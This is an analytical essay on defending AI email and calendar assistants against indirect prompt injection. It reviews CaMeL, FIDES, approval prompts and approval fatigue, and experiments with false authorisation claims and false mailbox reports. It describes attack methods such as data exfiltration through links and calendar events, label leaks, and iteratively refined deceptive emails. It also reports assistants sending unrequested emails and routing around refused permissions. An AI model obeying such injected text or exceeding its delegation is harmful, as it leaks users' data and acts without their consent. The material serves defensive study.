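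Both papers promote a competing system. CaMeL's score also depends heavily on preparation, because its privileged model has to write code for tool results it has not seen, whereas an ordinary assistant can look at a result and work out its structure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needs a full description of each tool's output to achieve reasonable results, and that AgentDojo does not supply these descriptions by default. It describes writing them as a modest, one-time job. A comparison that leaves them out would make CaMeL look worse than it is.

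CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only add a prompt or a filter, according to *ToolFence* (2026). Somebody also has to write and maintain its policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge is a burden. Willison is enthusiastic about the design, but admits that he still has trouble getting such policies right after two decades in application security. Ordinary users are unlikely to do better, so their protection depends heavily on the vendor's default settings.

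The labels can miss leaks. Garby and colleagues describe a program that must not reveal whether a bank balance exceeds a certain sum. It starts with a flag set to "rich" and clears it only in a branch that runs for poorer customers. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on the secret changes it. For a rich customer that step never runs, so the flag keeps its public label even though its value reveals that the balance exceeds the sum. They also found that CaMeL restarts a program after certain failures without tracking the restarts. Whether a check blocked an attempt reveals a little information, so repeated attempts can leak a secret bit by bit.

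An outsider would struggle to exploit the flag, because the model that writes the program has read nothing from outsiders. The program it writes for some request would have to contain such a gap by chance. But these gaps show that labels don't guarantee secrecy merely because ordinary code enforces them. Garby and colleagues built a system with a computer-checked proof that its tracking is sound. On the banking tasks, it withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks.

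### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a technique that security researchers have studied since the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present a more formal version for assistants, developed at Microsoft, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Their version gives each piece of data one label marking it as trusted or untrusted and another listing who may read it.

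When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one email, and Ben, Cleo and Dev another, a summary of the two is open only to Ben and Cleo:

{Ann, Ben, Cleo} ∩ {Ben, Cleo, Dev} = {Ben, Cleo}

Two rules then govern tool calls. The assistant may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. It may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

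Nobody can tell exactly which parts of its context a model used for an answer, so the software labels the answer with the strictest combination of all the labels in the context. A single email from a stranger then makes everything that follows untrusted, so a simple assistant that obeys the rules can do very little after opening the inbox.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables, as in the dual LLM pattern. It hides only the parts that would lower the planner's trust level, so the planner sees more than it would under Willison's original proposal. FIDES also lets the planner read limited answers about hidden content. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create an event if it finds one. The planner has a quarantined model answer only "yes" or "no". A second query extracts the date and participants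 into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. An injection can turn a "no" into a "yes" or supply a false date, but it cannot get the planner to do anything else, because the planner reads only the "yes" or "no".

Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when no attack was under way.

| Tasks | Simple assistant, rules off | Simple assistant, rules on | FIDES, rules on |
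|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With the rules off, hiding the content reduced the number of successful injections from 152 against the simple assistant to 21 against FIDES. No injections succeeded against either assistant when the rules were on.

The average over the four groups falls from 84% for the unprotected assistant to 50% for FIDES, which is hard to reconcile with Costa and colleagues' description of the loss of function as modest. Their claim that much of the loss comes from the model is better supported. By their count, 95% of the office tasks need no decision that depends on the content, which supports the expectation of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. FIDES failed many tasks because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary tool calls. With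 o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle variables better. Other failures were deliberate, as when the rules blocked the assistant from following the instructions in a file even though the user had told it to.

The result of zero successful attacks also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, but the developer of a real assistant has no such list of what attackers will use. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states that designs of this type also assume that the tools themselves are trustworthy. Copilot's code interpreter would have violated that assumption, because it had an outside connection when it was supposed to have none.

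The supplier's question remains difficult under these rules. Suppose the delivery date is in a message between the user and a warehouse colleague. The supplier is not a permitted reader of that message, so the rule on readers blocks an honest reply as well as a malicious one. If the developer drops that rule and checks only that the user's request led to the reply, the software will send the honest reply, but it could also send anything an injection has added. The software can detect that private data is about to go to the supplier, but not whether the user meant to share it.

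### Passing on only the needed fields

Labels require a new kind of assistant, but *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* describes a lighter method that works with an existing one. Tools often return far more than the task needs. An assistant looking up someone's email address may receive a full contact record with a telephone number, postal address and comments, any of which could contain an injection.

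Before the assistant calls a tool, the method has a language model specify which data to expect, in what format, and within what limits. For example, a date should have the form of a date, and an age should lie between 0 and 120. After the call, a model extracts the matching data, and the assistant receives only that data.

This does not work for a request to summarise an email, because the needed field is the whole text. For such cases the researchers added a second check, in which they show the text to a model and see whether it responds with a tool call. Text meant only for reading should not cause one. If it does, the software rejects the text or has the model remove the part responsible.

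On AgentDojo, the two steps together kept the average attack success rate below 1% with each of three open models. For every 100 tasks completed, between 0.2 and 1 attacks succeeded, compared with 3 to 6 for the best of the other defences tested, in which a model selects the permitted tools in advance. But the researchers used three standard attacks with fixed wording. A language model does the extraction by reading the stranger's text, so an attacker could try to adapt the injection to that model, as Nasr and colleagues did with other defences. No ordinary code checks the result the way CaMeL's interpreter does.

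The format is also a weak barrier for some fields. An attacker's email address is still a valid email address. Event titles can contain almost any text, and Nassi and colleagues put their injections there. Like removing hidden text, the method reduces what reaches the model, but it selects text by whether it is needed rather than whether it is visible, so it can also remove a legible injection.

A developer can get part of the benefit without a model. For an assistant that books appointments, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a calendar interface that returns free times but not event descriptions. An injection in a description then cannot reach the assistant, but the assistant also cannot tell the user what a meeting is about.

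### Closing exfiltration channels

A developer who cannot prevent an injection from reaching private data can still try to stop that data from being sent out. According to Willison, vendors have fixed almost all the flaws of this type that researchers reported in this way. The usual measures are to block automatic image loading in the assistant's answers, remove links to unknown sites, and cut off internet access for any program the assistant runs. Automatic image loading deserves particular attention because it can leak data without a click, as in EchoLeak.

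These measures are easy to adopt and inconvenience users little, since few people need a summary of their mail to contain pictures from unknown websites. Meta suggests further restricting an assistant that books travel, so that it can open web addresses returned by trusted sources but not ones it has composed itself. Private data can leak through an address only if someone puts it there, so this rule stops the leak without a list of dangerous sites. It would have blocked the web address in which Gemini included the day's event titles.

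It is hard to find every channel through which data can leave. Microsoft's lists of approved sites for Copilot included its own services, and Teams and Bing passed the data on. In Miggo's attack the channel was a calendar event, and in the supplier's case it is the reply that the user requested. A rule about who can read the data is more general than a list of websites, because it applies equally to emails, shared files and calendar entries. Such a rule would block the new event in Miggo's attack, because an outsider who was not allowed to see the private meetings could open it.

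Invisible characters in an outgoing reply need separate treatment because they can carry a secret even when the user has approved both the recipient and the visible text. Microsoft recommends removing such characters from what an assistant reads. Removing them from what it writes would prevent secrets from being hidden this way, though a model could still hide one in its choice of ordinary words.

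### False summaries and false data

Limiting an assistant's actions does not protect the user from false information in its answers. The summariser in Gibney's experiments reported a false invoice amount without making a tool call. It had no private data to steal and no way to send anything, so it avoided the trifecta and complied with the Rule of Two. Meta lists misinformation in the response among the harms that its rule does not cover. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Their basic design applies its rules to tool calls and treats a message to the user as harmless.

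Stricter labels help only a little here. The software could label a summary as untrusted, but every summary of a stranger's email would get the same label, and withholding them all would remove the feature. Labeling each sentence with the message it came from would at least show the user where to check.

False data can also end up in an action the user requested. In an example from the design patterns, an assistant sends today's schedule to the user's boss. It will send it to the right person, but an injection in one appointment can change what the schedule says. The same problem arises without any injected instruction. In the refund example of Zhang and colleagues, the assistant's plan to read the complaint and pay the refund is correct, but the buyer's complaint states too large a sum.

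*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supply false data instead of commands. They succeeded 49.1% of the time on AgentDojo against an assistant without added defences. Prompt Guard 2, a newer version of Meta's classifier, detected none of the 108 false-data texts, although it caught about a third of the ordinary injections. This is unsurprising, since a wrong number looks just like a right one. CaMeL in its strictest setting reduced the success rate to zero, because its labels record where a value came from, regardless of how the value looks. For example, a policy could require that a refund amount come from the order record.

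Such a policy works only if somebody has anticipated the case. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to define in practice than for a benchmark. A company that issues thousands of refunds can justify the work of specifying where the amount must come from. But the owner of a private mailbox makes requests that nobody has planned for, and the stranger's email is often the only source. If a plumber writes that the appointment has moved to Thursday, the software has no trusted record to check the date against.

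### Use in products

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the clearest example of a product that restricts exfiltration channels. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) credits Copilot for limiting links and images, although EchoLeak bypassed both limits. In 2025, Google also extended the confirmations that limit what Gemini can do without the user's approval.

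The stronger designs came from the same two companies, but they were tested on simulated accounts, and the results do not show that Copilot or Gemini uses them. Some evidence suggests that Copilot does not. In the summer of 2026, more than a year after Microsoft published FIDES and its code, Cato's researchers could still use an outside email to direct how Copilot handled internal data, and then to make it write a file or run a program. A planner that never read the email would not have followed those instructions.

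## Asking the user to approve actions

People who favor user approval want the assistant to ask before it does anything that could cause significant harm or be hard to undo, because only the user knows, for example, whether a supplier should receive a delivery date.

The case for asking is that requests are incomplete. Someone who tells an assistant to deal with the supplier's email has not decided whether the reply may mention the warehouse's internal schedule. No label or classifier can supply that decision, but a question at the right moment lets the user make it. Asking works however the attacker worded the email, and it also catches honest mistakes, such as a reply addressed to the wrong Anna. A few seconds of attention is a small burden compared with the harm of sending the payroll file to a stranger, because nobody can reliably recall an email.

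Supporters of the other views also rely on the user. CaMeL can ask the user about an unknown address, and Meta's Email-Bot may write to new contacts once a person has checked the draft.

### What a confirmation has to show

Some products ask "Allow this action?" without context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found this in ChatGPT Actions and in the default setting of Manus, another assistant, and points out that users can then only guess. Technical detail does not necessarily help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of assistants that work with files, gives the example of a prompt showing a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises any code inside the script. "Reply to the supplier?" also fails to show everything the user is approving, because it leaves out the attachment.

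*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain description of the action, a sign of how easily the user can undo it, the reason for it, and buttons to approve, reject or modify it. If the user does not answer, the assistant should wait. For the supplier's email, a confirmation might look like this:

```
Send this email?
To:           orders@supplier.example (you have not written here before)
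Text:         [the complete reply]
Attached:     payroll_march.xlsx
Prompted by:  email from orders@supplier.example, today, 09:14
You cannot undo this.
[Send]  [Edit]  [Cancel]
```

A request to approve an email needs to show the recipient's full address, because a sender can choose any display name, including a colleague's. It also needs to show the complete text and the list of attachments, since a leak may be in the last line. The message that prompted the action is often the best clue that something is wrong, because a user who only asked about tomorrow's meetings would find it strange that a stranger's invitation had led to an email.

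The software should copy these details from the tool call it is about to carry out. If the model writes the confirmation, an injection that misled the model can mislead the user as well. In the successful attacks by Wu and colleagues, the models' reasoning treated the harmful action as a step required to finish the user's task. A model misled in this way would give the user the same false reason, which would sound helpful. The explanation the *Guide* recommends has this weakness if it comes from the model's reasoning. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses prompts that describe the action without recommending approval, which at least avoids pushing the user to agree.

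The "prompted by" line is the hardest to fill in reliably. In a simple assistant, the software can only list every message the model has read since the request. Systems that track where data came from, such as CaMeL and FIDES, can shorten that list.

The user should approve an action by clicking a button that the software controls. Nassi and colleagues got a delayed action to run when the user thanked the assistant in the chat, so a model's interpretation of a chat message is poor evidence of consent. The approval should apply only to the recipient and text shown on the screen, and the software has to ask again if either changes.

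### One action, one type of action or a whole task

| Approval covers | What the user agrees to | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | This text goes to this address | The user sees the final details | Many requests |
| One type of action | The assistant may always send replies | Few requests | The permission also covers an injected reply |
| A whole task | The assistant may carry out a list of steps | One request, before work starts | The reply does not exist yet |

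*Reframing LLM Agent Security* warns that "always allow" choices reduce the number of requests by quietly extending what the assistant may do. The user is thinking of the harmless reply on the screen, but the permission also covers later replies. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, the coding assistants Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish one-time approvals from those that last for a session or longer. Setting permissions to expire helps, but an injection may already be in the inbox when the session begins.

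If the user approves a whole task at once, an injection can still change what the reply contains, as it can in the plan-then-execute pattern. The user could instead approve the plan at the start and the finished email at the end. Both decisions concern something the user can judge at the time.

Permission to use a tool is also different from permission to do a particular task with it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that an assistant can stay within its permissions and still exceed the task, for instance by sending an email nobody requested from an account it may use. The study also says that assistants look for another way when a user refuses permission. If a user refuses to let an assistant email an outsider, it might instead share a calendar entry containing the same information with that person. A refusal should therefore stop the data from reaching that person by any route, or the software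 should end the task.

### How many email assistants ask

Wu and colleagues examined 63 email assistants and found that 57 (90.48%) ran fully automated workflows. The other six required the user to confirm sensitive operations.

The researchers found the products by searching GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers publish software and models, and kept those they could connect to a test mailbox. The sample includes some popular projects, and 41 of the 63 had at least 1,000 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks. But each product counts equally, however many users it has. The result shows that many developers leave confirmation out, but it does not measure what share of people use an assistant that asks for confirmation, and it can't be generalized to Gemini or Copilot.

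Wu and colleagues report hijacking 63 assistants, including all six with mandatory confirmation. They counted an attack as successful when private data reached the attacker, so in those six cases either the confirmation did not cover that operation or somebody approved it. In a separate set of 480 controlled attempts, 127 failed, 12 of them because the assistant needed confirmation or further authorisation. A real user might have approved some of those 12.

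Confirmation also does not protect the user from a false summary, because the assistant takes no action that would need approval. Asking the user to approve the summary itself would not help, because they have nothing to compare it with.

A false summary can undermine a later confirmation as well. Suppose an assistant wrongly reports that a supplier has changed its bank account and then asks the user to approve a payment. The confirmation may show the new account number correctly, and the user will approve it because it matches the summary. Approval is a good safeguard only if the user has relevant information that did not come from the assistant. A link to the original email helps if the user opens it, but only a record from another source, such as an old invoice, can show that the email is false.

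### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many harmless actions stop reading the requests. If an assistant asks 40 times a week and one request a year is malicious, the user sees about 2,080 requests for each one that matters:

40 × 52 = 2,080

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* provides the most concrete evidence, from a study of 290 problem reports. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompts did not make clear what users were approving. At least six reports involved both problems. Unclear prompts and frequent prompts probably make each other worse, since people have little reason to read a request they cannot understand.

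Problem reports show what some users do when the number of requests becomes unbearable. A user who switches off all requests is less protected than one who receives only a few. The reports are not a random sample of users, so 80 out of 290 does not mean that 28% of people approve everything.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial assistants and found that their reliance on user approval creates a high risk of this kind of fatigue. Often the only alternative was automatic review by a language model, and users had little or no control over it. Automatic review avoids fatigue, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection* cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond deliberately ambiguous requests. If the reviewing model reads the stranger's email, the same injection may also manipulate it.

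Developers should be careful about using past approvals to decide when an assistant can stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the wish to keep working, and does not prove that the user trusts the assistant. If software stops asking after 50 quick clicks, the assistant could gain standing permission because the user wasn't paying attention.

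*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests monitoring whether reviewers accept more or fewer of an assistant's actions as they tire, rotating reviewers between tasks, and keeping them separate from anyone who benefits from approval. A company could take these steps for staff who review refunds all day. But the owner of a private mailbox has nobody to rotate with, and is both the reviewer and the person who wants the work finished.

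Most of this evidence comes from software developers, whose coding assistants may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon. An email assistant would normally have fewer consequential actions to confirm. Fatigue is a well-supported concern for email assistants too, but none of these figures measures how often a tired user would approve an injected email.

### Keeping approvals for a few actions

The main objection to requiring approval is that it defeats the purpose of delegation. Somebody who asks an assistant to answer 30 routine emails does not want to check 30 addresses and read 30 replies. An assistant that has to wait for each approval also cannot work while the user is asleep or in a meeting. Wu and colleagues accept that mandatory approval disrupts automation and describe the choice as a trade-off between security and usability.

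Supporters reply that most actions need no approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate with three outcomes. The software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically, and asks a person about the rest. It sorts them by how easily someone can reverse the action and how much damage a mistake would cause. For a mailbox, the rules might look like this:

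| Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| Block | Forwarding all future mail to an outside address |
| Allow | Searching, labelling, saving a draft |
| Ask | Emailing a new contact, sharing a file, permanently deleting mail |

A similar approach has greatly reduced approval requests in coding. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's report that its coding assistant, Claude Code, showed 84% fewer permission prompts when it could act without asking inside a sandbox. The figure doesn't show whether users read the remaining requests more carefully. Email is also harder to sandbox, because a message is useful only if it leaves the user's account.

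The reply to the objection is sound, but it depends on sorting actions correctly. Creating a calendar event looks harmless and easy to reverse, so most developers would probably allow it without asking, but Miggo's attack leaked private meetings this way. Deleting the event would not undo the leak once the outsider had read it.

### Settings made in advance

A user can also make some decisions once, before any suspicious message arrives. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three settings for new invitations:

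| Setting | Invitations that appear automatically |
|---|---|
| From everyone | All those sent directly to the user's address |
| Only if the sender is known | Those from contacts, the user's organisation and people the user has dealt with before |
| When I respond to the invitation in email | None |

In *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk*, a Techlicious article written after the Miggo report, Captain (2026) recommends the last setting. This setting keeps a stranger's text out of the answer to "What is on tomorrow?" until the user responds to the invitation. But the invitation still arrives as an email, and 9to5Google reports that Google sends this email even if the organiser chose not to send one. An assistant with access to the mailbox can therefore read the same text when the user asks for a summary of new mail.

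Sources differ on which Google Calendar invitation setting is the default. Google's help page lists the three settings without identifying a default. thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a summary of a Google announcement from August 2026, gives the default as "From everyone". Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, describes the known-sender setting as the default. The default may depend on the type or age of the account, so users should check their own settings.

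Employers can also change the default. Grossi (2026), in *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*, explains that Brown University switched its users from "From everyone" to known senders in March 2026. The university wanted to stop phishing aimed at people, but the change also keeps some injections out of the calendar. Users may switch back. Grossi expects the change to be most noticeable for staff who manage other people's calendars or often meet outsiders. Google's *Automatically add events to calendars* also describes organisations choosing the default and users being able to override it. According to thenote.app, administrators have also been able to restrict users' choice of settings since August 2026.

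Google also lets administrators control a warning that Calendar displays by default when a user invites guests from outside the organisation. They can turn it off for departments that often deal with outsiders. This would spare those departments many interruptions, but they are also the most likely to receive a stranger's invitation.

Disconnecting an app from the assistant is more thorough. Captain explains that Gemini users can switch off its access to Calendar, Gmail and other services, and Gemini then stops reading data from them. The user loses Gemini's help with those services but can keep others connected. Someone who uses Gemini only for appointments can disconnect Gmail, so that an injection in an invitation cannot make Gemini search old emails.

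These settings help only where the vendor offers a suitable one, and Microsoft offered none that would have stopped EchoLeak.

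## Whether instructions can be separated from information in correspondence

Most of the defences described so far rely on a division between instructions, which an assistant should take only from its user, and information, which it may take from anyone. Chen and colleagues trained a model to keep to this division, and CaMeL enforces it in software. In ordinary correspondence, the two are hard to separate. When a landlord asks for an answer by Friday, a manager approves a purchase, or a client moves a deadline, the message informs the reader, but the sender also expects the reader to act on it.

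Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued in May 2026 that researchers have misdescribed prompt injection. In their account, an injection works because the assistant misjudges the context of a request, and the attacker need not write anything that looks like a command. They accept that separating instructions from data makes sense for simple uses. An assistant that only summarises an inbox can report every request without acting on any of them. Separation becomes difficult when the user wants the assistant to act on what correspondents write, for instance by handling refunds or routine replies.

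### A refund email and contextual integrity

One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The approval is a factual claim, and the right decision depends on whether it is true. An assistant that disregards everything outsiders write will refuse a refund that the head did approve, while one that believes the claim will pay anyone who makes it.

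Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe what the assistant has to judge using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, the norms of the setting determine whether somebody may pass on a piece of information. A patient may tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor may not tell the patient's employer. The theory describes each flow of information with five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also apply to actions.

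| Parameter | Question | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is making the request? | An employee, if the address is genuine |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company, which pays |
| Information type | What data or action does the request concern? | A payment |
| Transmission principle | Under what condition do the norms allow it? | The head of department has approved the trip |

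Even if the first four answers are satisfactory, the refund still depends on the fifth. The same questions apply to cruder injections. A writer who imitates the developer's instructions misrepresents who sent the text, and one who orders the assistant to disregard the user claims authority they don't have.

An assistant that gets all five answers right must still decide whether the action is legitimate, for example whether it serves the user and treats other people fairly. An attacker who cannot falsify the facts can try to influence that judgement. Contextual integrity gives a developer questions to ask but does not supply the answers, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn against mistaking it for a solution.

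### Emails that differ in one clause

To test whether current defences can make such judgements, they had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to reply. In the other, it was neutral, and sometimes remarked that an automatic reply would be fine. Both versions mentioned an assistant or an automated reply, so that defences could not detect the false claim from this vocabulary, and neither contained the blunt commands that classifiers learn to recognise.

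The researchers first gave all 8,400 emails to two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier. They measured the results by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen email with a false claim a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral email. A perfect classifier reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

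Meta did not train either classifier for this task, so the result shows a gap in their coverage, not a general inability to detect injections. A better classifier could probably learn to detect claims of authorisation. But its only input would be the email, which is not enough to establish which claims are true or what the user asked for.

The second test included the user's request. In half the cases the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have sent any email. In the other half the user asked for replies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to ignore instructions in third-party content. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

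| Model | Summary only, neutral | Summary only, false claim | Replies allowed, neutral | Replies allowed, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The training made the model more likely to exceed the user's request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training suppressed responses to the typical form of an injection without teaching the model to respect the limits of what the user delegated. The trained model may also be more inclined to use its tools, since it completed more ordinary tasks than plain Llama in tests by Chen and colleagues.

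The false claim itself had little effect, raising the rate by about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign. Both models sent many unrequested replies without it, partly because the system prompt told the assistant to send an email directly whenever appropriate and not to ask the user first. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these two models handle loosely worded delegation badly, but weak evidence that false claims deceive them.

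SecAlign also did worse at reporting attacks. The researchers asked both models to summarise emails containing 4,300 injections from the LLMail-Inject contest and to warn the user about suspicious content. Neither model sent anything, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. A model that has learned to ignore injected instructions may also fail to warn the user about them.

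### Revising the false claims

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model, was far less susceptible than Llama to these emails. It sent an unauthorised email in one of the 150 scenarios (0.67%) where the user had asked only for a summary or something similar. In the published example, it told the user that the email claimed an authorisation the user had never given, and that it would not act on the email.

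Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then used a second copy of the model as an attacker. It wrote an email with a false claim of authorisation, then revised the email after a judge model assessed the assistant's response. Each scenario allowed three independent series of up to 15 emails, and a series ended as soon as the assistant sent a message. The attacker succeeded in 145 of 150 scenarios (96.7%), and its first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. The assistant now attributed the false claim to the user, whereas before it had attributed it to the email.

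The attacker had seen the assistant's system prompt, and the judge saw every response, which is more access than a stranger normally has. But when the researchers sent the best emails unchanged to other models, the attacks succeeded in 63.3% of cases with GPT-5.4, 89.3% with GPT-5.2 and 92.6% with Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker could therefore prepare an email on one model and use it against another.

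The harm in these tests was mostly small. Any unauthorised email counted as a successful attack, and the printed examples were routine confirmations, such as one that a team had attended a training course. The 96.7% figure therefore does not measure the chance that an outsider could obtain a payroll file. In one round the assistant declined to send the confirmation because it would go into a formal compliance record, which suggests that the assistant weighs the consequences.

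A further series tested the second stage, in which the assistant judges legitimacy. The attacker was supposed to argue that a reply would serve the user's interests, without falsely claiming that the user had given permission. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, even though the system prompt now told the assistant to check with the user when in doubt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the figure as qualitative because the attacking model often broke its rules by claiming that the user had agreed.

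The false claims in the main series were about the user's permission, which an assistant's software can record reliably because the user normally gives it through the assistant's own interface. A developer could rule that no email can grant the assistant permission to send anything, whatever the email reports about the user. CaMeL comes close to this, since its planner reads only the user's request. Users who had given permission by email would have to repeat it to the assistant, a small inconvenience. The experiment shows that models can be fooled when left to judge such claims by their wording, but it does not show that the claims are impossible to check.

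### False reports about the mailbox

An attacker can also lie about the state of the user's account. Wu and colleagues wrote emails that misstated the condition of the mailbox and presented the attacker's goal as the fix. They compared these emails with other kinds of injection on four software frameworks and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The goals were to steal private mail, send phishing messages, show the user a false answer, and delete messages or clutter the mailbox. They tried each kind of attack 480 times.

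| Kind of email | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Four standard injections | 4.58–8.13% |
| Text by a model that knew only the goal | 14.38% |
| Text by a model told to write like a mail administrator | 22.50% |
| Best of three methods that refine the text automatically | 33.13% |
| False report about the mailbox's condition | 73.54% |

Standard injections openly compete with the user's request, and the models mostly rejected them. The false reports succeeded about nine times as often as the most successful of the four standard injections. An official tone explains only part of this. When Wu and colleagues removed the false condition but kept the reasoning built on it, the success rate fell to 23.13%, close to the rate for emails that only sounded like an administrator's. All the models were vulnerable to the false reports, with success rates ranging from 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to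 85% for DeepSeek V3.2.

Defences that work on the text barely helped. Spotlighting and three similar methods left the attack success rate above 71%. A prompt that specifically warned the model about unverified reports on the mailbox reduced it to 60.63%. The model still had to decide from the wording whether a report was true, and a well-written false report looks the same as a true one.

Wu and colleagues therefore built a check outside the model. Before the assistant takes an action that depends on the mailbox's condition, the software queries the mail provider directly over the user's authenticated connection. The provider can report how much storage is in use, how many messages there are and whether any delivery has failed. If its records contradict the email, the software blocks the action. If they agree, a second check tests whether the tool, the recipient and the extent of the action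 fit the user's task, because even a full mailbox is no reason to send its contents to an unknown address.

With this system in place, none of the 480 attacks succeeded, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The system used two checks together, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the comparison with the provider's records. But checking the facts probably contributed a good deal, because two defences that checked only permissions or fit with the user's task had let 26.67% and 37.50% of attacks succeed.

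The check covers only one subject, so an attacker who knows about it can lie about something else on which the mail provider has no records, such as an approval or a change of bank account.

### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue from this difficulty that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this type without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the assistant.

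1. In the first, the head of department approved the refund, so the assistant should pay it.
2. In the second, the head did not approve it and the sender invented the approval, so the assistant should refuse.
3. The assistant receives exactly the same information in both cases: the same email, the same history and the same results from whatever checks it can run.
4. Its decision can depend only on that information. If it pays with probability p in the first case, it must also pay with probability p in the second.

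The chance of paying the forged request is then p, and the chance of refusing the genuine one is 1 − p:

P(pays | forged) + P(refuses | genuine) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two error rates must therefore be 50% or more. An assistant that always makes the same decision on the same information gets one of the cases wrong every time.

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests that it cannot tell apart, of which 950 are genuine and 50 are forged.

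| Share the assistant acts on | Forged requests carried out | Genuine requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0 |
| 90% | 45 | 95 |
| 50% | 25 | 475 |
| 0% | 0 | 950 |

Moving from 90% to 50% stops 20 more forgeries and turns away 380 more honest correspondents. The right choice depends on the cost of each error. If carrying out a forged request does c times as much harm as refusing a genuine one, the total harm is

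50 × p × c + 950 × (1 − p)

Acting on every request does less harm than refusing them all when c is below 19, and more harm when c is above 19. Acting on only a share of the requests is never better than both of these policies. An assistant that only confirms attendance at a training course can reasonably act on every request, while one that pays refunds may have to refuse until somebody confirms the approval.

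The proof applies to any reader, not only to language models. A human accountant or a more intelligent model with only the same email would face the same two error rates, because the missing fact is not in the text. Companies have long dealt with this problem by getting more information before they decide whether to pay an invoice. They telephone the supplier or ask for a purchase order.

The proof also applies only if there are two situations that the assistant cannot distinguish. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian write in their appendix that the theorem does not prove that such a pair exists in every deployment. The proof therefore does not support the claim in their abstract that an attacker "can always construct a context" in which a blocked action looks legitimate. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as assistants gain autonomy. This is plausible, but assistants are also gaining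 access to more records against which to check claims, and the theorem does not show which will grow faster.

Most requests also differ in ways that matter, such as the amount, the timing or the sender's earlier behaviour. Better training can help a model use these clues to reduce both kinds of error at once. The theorem's limit applies only to requests that remain indistinguishable after the assistant has used every clue.

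### Verifying the sender and the claim

Verification reduces the number of requests that the assistant can't identify as genuine or forged. Suppose 950 of 1,000 requests are genuine and 50 are forged, and a reliable check confirms 900 of the genuine ones and none of the forged ones. If the assistant carries out only the confirmed requests, it blocks all 50 forgeries but also refuses 50 genuine requests. Without the check, it would have to refuse all 950 genuine requests to block every forgery.

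**Authenticating the sender** is one such check, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention cryptographic proof of identity as an example. With a digital signature, the recipient's software can confirm that the holder of a particular key wrote a message and that nobody has altered it since. This settles the first of the five parameters but not the fifth. A signature on the employee's refund email proves that the employee wrote it, but the company would need a signed approval from the head of department to prove that the head agreed.

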